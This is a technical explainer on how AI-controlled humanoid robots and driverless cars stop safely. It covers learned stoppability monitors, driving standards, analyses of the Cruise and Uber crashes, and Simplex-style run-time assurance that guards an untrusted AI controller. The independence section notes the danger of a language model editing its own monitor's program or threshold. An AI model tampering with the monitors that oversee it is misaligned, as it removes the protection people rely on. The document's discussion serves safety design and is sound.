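The last column matters most for safety, because there is no warning when the monitor misses an unstoppable state. In simulation, targeted sampling did nearly as well as even sampling of the same 54 runs, with about 40 per cent fewer labels. It did much better than even sampling that used a similar number of labels, but some of that advantage may come from drawing on 54 runs instead of 30.

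On the real robot, the monitor recognised more of the unstoppable states but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the stoppable ones. The test used five new runs, and the correct answers seem to have come from simulating stops from the recorded states rather than from stopping the robot itself. Sun and colleagues left it to future work to have the monitor switch the robot from its task to the stopping routine.

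Changing the monitor's threshold, α, can make it more cautious. The paper defines a higher α as more cautious, but in the simulation results below, a lower α is more cautious, apparently because the network's output is a score for danger.

| Threshold | Stoppable states recognised | Unstoppable states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.53 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
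| 0.57 | 98.9% | 81.5% |

At its most cautious setting, the monitor misses about one in 160 unstoppable states. But it also raises a false alarm in 38 per cent of stoppable states, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would get little work done.

The monitor also performed worse when floor friction was higher, with the share of unstoppable states it recognised falling from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. The simulated robot's feet gripped the floor instead of slipping slightly, so the sudden stop tipped it over the edges of its feet, a kind of fall the monitor had not learned to predict. Changing the damping of the joints or the strength of the motors' responses made almost no difference to the monitor's accuracy.

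### Why a learned probability is not a guarantee

The monitor only estimates how often a stop would succeed in situations like those in its training data. The friction test shows how quickly the estimate can go wrong in other situations. A certified stop needs a limit on dangerous failures that holds in use, including failures of the sensors and the computer that runs the network.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the simulator and on how well the samples represent reality. They limit the method to a known task in a known place, start the simulated stops from states the real robot has reached, and vary the simulated physics to cover some of the remaining difference between simulation and reality. They also argue that a designer can compensate for the rest by choosing a more cautious threshold.

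Sun and colleagues go too far when they argue that recognising more than 99 per cent of unstoppable states satisfies the requirements of safety integrity level (SIL) 2 in the related standard IEC 62061. SIL 2 does have a similar target for safety functions that are rarely needed, which must fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred. But a monitor that runs all the time must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even for the easier target, the evidence would have to cover the whole stop under real conditions. The 99 per cent comes from a simulated test of the prediction alone, and the figure for the real robot was 94.1 per cent.

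A few months later, Ding and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a monitor of this kind can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide the failure rate required for certification.

Testing alone is unlikely to show soon that a robot's stop is reliable enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the stop fails dangerously less than once per million hours, a manufacturer would need about 3 million hours of representative use without such a failure. Agility's robots have logged about 65,000 hours of operation in total.

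### When the robot cannot stop safely

An operator may press the stop button when the robot can no longer stop safely. Humanoids typically respond with a fixed manoeuvre, whether or not it can work. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (September 2026) proposes a system called Safe-Stop that first checks whether the robot can stop safely. It learns both the stopping routine and two estimates of whether the routine will succeed.

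One estimate is a probability learned from the results of attempts to stop, much like V_stop. The other comes from a Hamilton-Jacobi backup, which works backwards through the robot's possible movements. Such a calculation generally values a state by how close it is to failure or to the goal, and by the value of the states that can follow it. This gives a separate indication of whether the robot can still recover.

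The robot begins the stop only if both estimates indicate that the stop is feasible. Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement as the robot goes down. Requiring both estimates to agree makes it less likely that one wrong estimate will lead the robot to begin a stop it cannot complete. This helps less if both are wrong for the same reason, such as a faulty sensor or an unfamiliar floor.

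The stopping routine and the estimates do not depend on what the robot was doing before the order to stop, so they can be used with new tasks without retraining. That would be an advance on the monitor that Sun and colleagues built for one task. But Safe-Stop may not be able to predict collisions with a particular conveyor, which were the main problem in their experiment.

Damping is a useful last resort because it needs much simpler software than balancing does, but the robot still falls and may land on someone. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, in which a predictor detects when a fall has become unavoidable and a learned controller then protects the head and hands by landing the robot on sturdier parts. The method is designed to limit damage to the robot rather than to keep it from hitting people.

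### Standards for robots that balance

Prather and Keller say stability is the main obstacle to standards for humanoid robots. Most existing robot standards were written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without having to balance, and they argue that extending these rules will not be enough. They want agreed ways to measure how well a robot keeps its balance and to test whether that is safe enough. They propose that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.

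ISO is drafting a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. In June 2026 it was at stage 30.20, when a committee reviews a draft, and it still needed wider consultation and approval before publication. The draft applies to industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers robots that balance on wheels and robots with two or four legs.

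The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will not cover robots in homes or robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A planned second part will deal with how companies install the robots for particular uses, which would include the layout of a work cell.

Agility proposed a new ISO standard for robots like Digit and is helping to write it. The company knows the problem well, but it has a commercial interest in rules that its robots can meet.

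### Kneeling before anything goes wrong

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. Agility says the robot watches for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down (press release quoted in Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (described in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

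Kneeling or sitting gives the robot less far to fall. If it can hold the pose without its motors, it also becomes fail-passive, so cutting the power is safe again. Digit 5 gets down because a person is near, when its balancing software is probably still working. A robot that waited for a fault might no longer be able to kneel.

This approach depends on noticing the person early enough, which Digit 5 uses AI to do. It also doesn't cover some cases, such as a controller that fails while the robot is standing beside someone. According to Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, a supervisor will also be able to stop the robot at once with a handheld control from another company, FORT Robotics. The robot must still do something safe when it receives the stop signal.

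Agility plans to ship its Digit 5 humanoid in 2027. Humanoids with legs are still less predictable than similar robots on wheels, and a greater risk to people nearby, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). A humanoid upper body on a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright when the power goes off, so a factory with level floors can avoid much of the danger by using wheeled robots instead.

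## How a driverless car brings itself to a stop

A car won't fall over if it loses power, but it still has to get to a reasonable stopping place. With no driver on board, the system that has just developed a fault may have to drive it there. This minimal risk manoeuvre is a short piece of driving, so it can go wrong in the same ways as any other driving.

### From fault to standstill

The usual terms come from *J3016* (2021), in which SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, defines levels of driving automation. A Level 3 system drives the car but can ask a person to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. A Level 4 system must work without that person, though only in the places and conditions it was designed for. If it can't continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE calls this the "fallback" and treats it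 as a separate ability, because a system that drives well in traffic may not be able to get the car out of traffic safely.

SAE gives two reasons for a car to begin the manoeuvre: a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably, and an exit from the permitted conditions, such as the edge of a mapped area or the start of heavy snow. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, requires the car to diagnose its own faults and to anticipate leaving its permitted conditions. Passengers must also be able to request the manoeuvre, and a crash triggers it too. An amendment on automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds an exception. If a brief positioning error makes a car appear to have left its permitted area,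 the car may carry on once it has confirmed where it is.

The system then has to choose a manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest types. A car making a "straight stop" brakes without following the lane, while a car making an "in-lane stop" keeps steering between the lane markings. A second part, which ISO registered as a project in August 2024, deals with stopping on the road shoulder. The published part doesn't cover how a car detects failures or decides to begin a manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

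During the manoeuvre, the EU rules require the car to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², a little over half of what hard braking achieves, though it may brake harder after a severe failure. The car must stop in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, and must allow for any weakening of the brakes or steering caused by the fault.

Some failures leave the automated system unable to perform any manoeuvre. SAE has a separate term, "failure mitigation strategy", for a function of the vehicle itself that then brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It is a driverless car's closest equivalent to the emergency stop on a factory machine, because it works without the system that normally controls the motion.

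Finally, the EU rules require the car to warn its passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights, and in an emergency to unlock any automatic doors when it is safe. It may move off again only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Under guidance proposed for new UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It may end up in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space, depending on the situation and what it can still do.

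The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted those rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is weaker than "minimal". The version that lets countries recognise each other's approvals is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, participating countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

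### Where to stop

Each manoeuvre depends on different equipment and has different dangers.

| Manoeuvre | What the car still needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes | The car leaves its lane on a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brakes, steering and a view of the lane | Another vehicle hits it from behind |
| Shoulder stop | The same, plus a view of the next lane and the shoulder | A collision on the way across |
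| Driving to a parking space | Nearly everything it needs for normal driving | A second fault on the way |

Stopping in a straight line is reasonable on a straight road, but on a bend it can take the car out of its lane. A car travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² needs 6.9 seconds and 96 m to stop. If the road bends with a radius of 500 m and the car goes straight on, it ends up about 9 m to the side of where it should be, more than two lanes away. Braking at 7 m/s² reduces the sideways error to about 3 m, which is one good reason to allow harder braking after a severe failure, although it gives the driver behind less time to react.

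An in-lane stop leaves the car stationary where other drivers expect moving traffic. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 97 m to stop. Anyone who comes round a bend and sees the car from less than that distance has to swerve or hit it. The danger lasts as long as the car stays there. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 would come up behind it in ten minutes.

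Pulling over removes most of that danger but takes longer. If the same car starts in the middle lane of a motorway and needs 5 seconds to cross into the slow lane and another 5 to reach the hard shoulder, it travels 278 m before it starts to brake. The whole manoeuvre takes 17 seconds and 374 m, assuming the car finds a gap immediately. Throughout, it needs to detect traffic beside and behind it. If a fault has disabled the sensors on that side, crossing the lane could be more dangerous than stopping in it.

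The best choice can therefore change during the manoeuvre, and the ISO classification allows the type to change. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to match the different ways a system can degrade. A car with all its sensors working would try to reach the shoulder or a parking space, while one that had lost its side view would stop in its lane.

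Such a hierarchy needs a lower limit, or almost any stop can count as success. SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition accepts even a stop in the current lane. This weakness showed during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, appeared to stop in junctions and live traffic lanes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE should set a minimum standard for the condition. On this view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3.

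A minimum standard could require a car to use whatever systems still work, but it could not require every car to reach the shoulder, because a car with failed steering may be unable to. The Waymo cars had working brakes and steering, but some were waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. This kind of stranding concerns fleets more than single cars.

Smith describes streets blocked during the power cut, not collisions, so we can't tell from that account how often other drivers run into stopped robotaxis. The new UN rules may not produce that figure either. In an April 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE noted that the text requires manufacturers to report a failure to reach the mitigated risk condition, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic while the car is stopping. A stop just past a blind bend would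 therefore count as successful.

### What has to keep working

A factory machine can fail passively because its safe state doesn't depend on the failed parts. But a car on a motorway needs enough backup parts to complete the stop: a computer, brakes, steering, a power supply and some of the sensors. SAE gives the example of a Level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a backup to reach a minimal risk condition.

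Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026), a company blog post from August, describes two onboard computers that normally share the work as one unit, with each able to take over if the other has a fault. The car makes all its driving decisions on board, so it doesn't need a radio link to stop. In a separate account of its backup systems, Waymo lists redundant steering and braking, backup power and sensors with overlapping fields of view. That account gives the second computer a smaller role, running in the background and bringing the car to a safe stop if the first one fails. Waymo (2026) says that its newest sensors include short-range lidars, which measure distance with laser light and back up the cameras close to the car.

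Running both computers all the time makes a fault more likely to show up early. A spare that is kept switched off can break without anyone noticing until the car needs it. But the August post gives no failure rates, and it doesn't explain whether a car that has lost a computer finishes its trip or pulls over.

Suppose that each of a car's two computers fails once in 10,000 hours, independently of the other. If one fails and the car takes 17 seconds to stop, the chance that the other fails in that time is about 1 in 2 million, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the car carries on for an hour. A car that has just switched to its backup should therefore look for somewhere to stop, even if it is still driving normally.

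However, computers don't always fail independently, because two of them can share a power cable, a cooling system or a software bug. If only 1 per cent of the failures in this example disabled both, the car would lose them together about once in a million hours. It would lose the second by coincidence during the 17-second stop only about once in 10 billion hours. Almost all the remaining risk would come from shared causes, so adding a third computer of the same kind would help little. It would help more to give the two computers separate power and perhaps to use a much simpler program for the stop.

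Both computers can also produce the same wrong result without either malfunctioning. Something close to this happened in the best-documented case of a minimal risk manoeuvre injuring someone.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco ran over a woman, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it pulled over. She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Two investigations followed, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a single timeline.

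The robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the woman started across the road on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be clear by the time it arrived. She did clear the lane, but oncoming traffic then blocked her path and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

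The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, in view of the robotaxi's camera. About a second later, the software could no longer track her continuously.

| Time from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the woman |
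| −0.78 s | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
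| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a mode that brings the car to a stop |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Smart Cities Dive reported both figures from the law firm's report, and Cruise gave the same distance in a statement.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered the lane. The stopping formula gives a similar result. At the car's speed, braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 4.8 m, which leaves 1.7 m, or about 0.2 seconds, for any delay, but the car took about half a second to send the braking command.

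The second stop was also slow. The mode that ended the pull-over was supposed to stop the car immediately, but it slowed the car gradually over three seconds. The car could have stopped in about half a second, even from its highest speed during the pull-over. Without the slip, which cut the manoeuvre short, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet (30 m).

### What the car misjudged

According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent identified three errors that led the car to move again. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it misidentified both the part of the car that had hit her and the car's position. It classified the crash as a side impact, which would normally mean that something had struck the car and was now beside it. In that case, getting out of the traffic is a sensible response.

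The software misclassified the impact because it judged its type from what it had been tracking just beforehand, and the car's own bodywork hid much of the woman from the lidar at that range. Koopman points out that a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them.

The car had also braked for her in the first place. By then it was no longer reliably tracking a pedestrian, only occupied space ahead, and it made an emergency stop on the assumption that whatever was there might be a person. Two seconds later it drove off, no longer acting on that assumption. If the software had used the assumption to decide what to do next, there would have been a strong reason for the car to stay where it was, even without knowing where she had gone.

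Exponent found no hardware or software failure. A second computer running the same programs would presumably have produced the same result, and backup brakes and steering would have carried out the same pull-over. Redundancy lets a car complete the manoeuvre its software selects even if a part fails, but this helps only if the manoeuvre is the right one.

These findings come from investigations that Cruise and its owner commissioned while the company was trying to win back its permits. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports describe events as favourably to Cruise as possible, and parts of Exponent's report are blacked out. But the timings come largely from the car's own data, and they reflect badly on Cruise.

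In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because the software that detects collisions and selects the response could make a car pull over when it should have stayed put. The update was meant to keep the car stationary after a crash like this one, but that still depends on the software recognising that kind of crash.

### When to stay put after a crash

Pulling over is a good default after a burst tyre, but after a collision with a person it is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. Suppose that waiting in the lane for a few minutes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of another crash, and that this crash would be as harmful as dragging somebody. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that somebody is underneath is greater than 1 in 1,000. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, after an impact with something the software had classified as a possible person, the risk of dragging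 somebody clearly outweighs the risk of waiting.

Koopman similarly concludes that a car should not move at all after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. If it can't, it should wait for remote staff to look. Koopman argues in the later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and the video and sound left them in little doubt about what had happened. But the car had started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone to intervene.

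The EU rules on crashes don't clearly require this. After an accident, the system must aim to stop the car and then to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It must confirm that the car is in a safe operating state before resuming normal driving, but a pull-over is not normal driving. Other provisions require it to take account of vulnerable road users and to stop in the safest possible place, from which a careful manufacturer would conclude that the car should sometimes stay where it is. But a less careful manufacturer could read the same rules as an instruction to pull over after a crash, as the Cruise car did.

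Cruise's cars had already drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the decision to have them clear the lane so quickly. The Waymo cars that waited for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut show the drawback of the opposite policy. But those requests came in a rush from all over the city, on a day when Waymo's fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Collisions with pedestrians are far rarer, so a company can have somebody check every one. If nobody answers, the car can stay where it is with its hazard lights on until someone arrives to look underneath.

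## Automatic stops: triggers, false alarms and independence from the AI

A machine has to stop itself when a person would be too slow to stop it. The Cruise car set off again a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, so no supervisor could have kept it where it was. Many emergencies leave more time than that, but still too little for a person. At 50 km/h, a car 30 m from an obstacle must start braking within 1.17 seconds to avoid hitting it.

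Fighter aircraft already have a similar safeguard. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three increasingly urgent orders to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce a general method for guarding a controller that nobody can fully trust.

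For an automatic stop, engineers must decide in advance what a person would otherwise judge on the spot. They have to choose what the machine monitors, how much evidence triggers a stop, which manoeuvre follows and who may let the machine move again.

### A simple controller that guards a complex one

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will drive safely in every situation. Engineers can instead verify a much smaller system that takes over when the network is about to cause harm. The general approach is run-time assurance, and its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. It has four parts:

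- The complex controller does the machine's normal work. It can be an AI system or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it safe.
- The trusted controller does much less, such as braking to a halt in the lane, and is simple enough to verify.
- The monitor tracks the state of the machine and the commands from the complex controller.
- The switching rule determines whose commands reach the motors and brakes.

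In Auto GCAS, the pilot is the complex controller. The trusted controller performs a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, a 2017 paper on Simplex systems, describes a rule for switching from a complex controller to a trusted one. The trusted controller must take over immediately if waiting one more control interval could let the machine enter a forbidden state, either during that interval or after the switch.

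This rule doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a company can retrain its AI without verifying the guard again. Hobbs and colleagues still want developers to have some confidence in the complex controller, because the guard covers only the dangers its designers specified.

### Why the switch has to come early

If a monitor waits until the machine breaks a safety rule, a collision may already be inevitable. The monitor has to switch control to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover.

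At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 m to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the AI might accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the trusted controller has to take over when the obstacle is still 15.6 m away. With one check a second, it has to take over at 32.9 m. A slow monitor therefore interrupts the AI much earlier, often for obstacles that the AI would have avoided.

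Engineers can calculate beforehand the states from which a machine can recover, or the machine can simulate its own recovery while it runs. Auto GCAS takes the second approach. It projects the recovery manoeuvre ahead of the aircraft and starts it when the projected path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. For humanoids, Sun and colleagues built a learned monitor that estimates whether a stop would succeed. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still identifies knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on safe switching rules.

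Even the trusted controller doesn't have to be proven safe in advance if the machine can check each of its plans at run time, as *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved. The machine keeps the last recovery plan that passed the check and follows it if no newer plan passes. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16s avoided colliding even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. A humanoid could check its balancing software the same way, but it would need an accurate simulation of its feet and the floor that is fast enough to run during a step.

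### The control-barrier condition

A hard switch makes for an abrupt ride, and a machine near the boundary can flip back and forth between its two controllers. Another form of run-time assurance limits the AI's commands gradually. It uses a function h(x), which is positive when the machine is in a safe state x and falls to zero at the edge of the safe region. Every command has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h(x)

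where dh/dt is the rate at which the safety margin changes under that command, and γ (gamma) is a positive constant that the designer chooses. When the margin is large, it may shrink quickly. As it approaches zero, the permitted rate of shrinkage also approaches zero, so the machine cannot cross the edge.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the margin can be the distance left after braking to a stop, h = s − v²/(2b), where s is the gap, v is the speed and b is the car's maximum deceleration. The table shows what the condition requires at 50 km/h, with b = 7 m/s² and γ = 1 per second.

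| Margin left after braking | Least deceleration required |
|---|---|
| 13.9 m | None, but the car may not accelerate |
| 10 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 5 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 0 m | 7.0 m/s² |

A filter between the AI and the brakes can then send the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested. The AI may hold its speed in the top row but must brake fully in the bottom row.

The safety guarantee holds only if the real car behaves as the model assumes. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 24 m to stop, but a filter designed for 7 m/s² would delay full braking until only 13.8 m remained.

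### How sure the monitor should be

A monitor usually has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability of a real hazard, L_stop the harm of a needless stop and L_hazard the harm of a missed one. Stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)·L_stop, because the stop is needless with probability 1 − p. Carrying on has an expected loss of p·L_hazard. The machine should stop when carrying on is worse:

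p·L_hazard > (1 − p)·L_stop

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > L_stop/(L_stop + L_hazard)

If a missed hazard is 50 times as harmful as a needless stop, the machine should stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so it should stop even when there is a 97 per cent chance that nothing is wrong.

The threshold should vary with the situation. If stopping in a fast motorway lane is ten times as harmful as stopping on a quiet street, the threshold on the motorway rises to 10/60, or about 17 per cent. The derivation also assumes that the stop comes in time to prevent all the harm. If it would prevent only a tenth, L_hazard falls to a tenth of its value, and the threshold again rises to about 17 per cent.

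All of this requires a true probability, which a learned monitor's score may not be.

### Why most stops can be false alarms

Hazards are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor assesses a million driving situations, 100 of which are hazardous. If it recognises 99 per cent of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the harmless situations, it will produce 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones.

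| Situations | Number | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

When this monitor raises an alarm, the chance of a real hazard is only 1 per cent, so about 99 in every 100 stops are needless. The machine should not stop on the alarm alone, because stopping is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 2 per cent. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent to reach that threshold, and there would still be about 50 needless stops for every justified one.

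During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. A false alarm can therefore do much more harm than the unnecessary stop, because it can lead people to give up the protection altogether. The developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They based their limit for false alarms on a 1995 study of when pilots would pull up themselves, and counted a recovery as nuisance-free if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still prevent a crash.

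Road vehicles have the same problem on a larger scale, because the European Union has required automatic emergency braking on newly registered cars since July 2024. Needless braking creates a new danger and erodes drivers' trust, according to *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025). Needless braking is also hard to count, because test engineers often have to judge for themselves whether the car was right to brake.

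A good system can do far better than the one in the example. Engineers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto trained a neural network to trigger emergency braking and deployed it in hundreds of thousands of cars. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* that it braked correctly more than 100 times for every false activation, over more than a billion kilometres. To match that ratio, the monitor in the example could raise only about one false alarm per million harmless situations. The ratio doesn't show how many hazards the network missed, but cars with the network drove 35 per cent farther between accidents than cars with a purely rule-based system.

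### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat. Uber had designed its software to hold back emergency braking for one second because it was worried about false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the events from the car's data.

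| Time from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −5.6 s | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| −5.2 to −2.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| −1.5 s | The software places her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
| −1.2 s | It places her fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
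| −0.2 s | The hold ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| −0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 s | The operator brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

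The one-second hold was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when the hold began. When the hold ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it could only soften the impact.

At the start of the hold, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the most the software allowed, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. But even without the hold, it could not have braked that hard immediately, because the software also limited how fast braking could build up. At that limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking.

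The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had relied mainly on the operator to respond in an emergency that left about a second to act.

Uber had some reason to worry about hard braking. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car, but that count doesn't show how many followed needless braking. After the crash, Uber removed the hold, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and let the car brake hard to reduce the force of a collision. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop.

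### Waiting for confirmation

Waiting for a second reading reduces false alarms. In *LSRE* (2025), a learned hazard detector wrongly flagged 8.29 per cent of the frames in half an hour of simulated normal driving. Requiring the warning to persist cut this to 0.98 per cent. Uber's mistake was to wait for a fixed time nearly as long as the time left before the collision.

The effect of delaying a stop depends on when the delay begins. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) simulated cars that warn each other by radio at blind junctions. Braking 2 seconds before the predicted collision prevented every crash. Braking 1.5 seconds before still prevented about 99 per cent of crashes, with less risk of needless braking.

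A better rule shortens the wait as the danger grows. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency-braking monitor that normally waits for several consecutive laser scans to agree before braking, so that one noisy measurement does not stop the car. But it brakes at once if an object is already close and blocks enough of the car's path.

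Engineers can fix the cause of some false alarms without delaying the stop. The first version of a camera-based brake in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 simulated frontal collisions, but also in 29 of 46 harmless runs. Most of the false alarms came from cars parked at the kerb. The software drew a rectangle around each car, and when the car was at an angle to the camera, the rectangle's lower corners extended into the road.

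### What independence requires

A monitor that shares the AI's faults cannot protect anyone from them. An independent automatic stop should meet these requirements:

- It has its own sensors, so that one misleading camera image cannot deceive both systems.
- It runs on its own computer.
- It has its own power supply, which also keeps the brakes working.
- Its commands reach the brakes by a path that the AI cannot block, delay or reprogram.
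- It latches, so the stop continues even if the trigger disappears.
- The machine does not restart by itself. A person first confirms that the cause has gone.
- Somebody tests the whole chain regularly, from the sensor to the brakes.

The Simplex guarantee depends on the monitor and the trusted controller running correctly, which is hard to ensure if they share a computer with the AI. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs them on a separate chip to protect a machine whose main controller is infected with malware. The same separation matters when a language model writes its own control code, because the model should not be able to edit the monitor's program or threshold.

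The monitor that Pan and colleagues built for a test car comes close to this standard. It has its own lidar, mounted low at the front, its own small computer and authority over the brakes. But it relies on the main AI for the car's planned path, so if the AI sends one path and drives another, the monitor checks the wrong stretch of road.

The Volvo in the Tempe crash had its own automatic emergency braking, separate from Uber's software, but Uber disabled it whenever that software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize between conflicting braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Uber then changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which command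 should take priority, and left the Volvo system on.

Whether an automatic stop should latch (hold until a person resets it) depends on the machine and on what triggered the stop. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre only until the aircraft is clear of the ground, because a jet, unlike a truck, cannot stop and wait for an inspection. A robot arm that has paused because someone walked past may reasonably resume by itself, but a machine that stopped because its AI gave a dangerous command should wait for a person.

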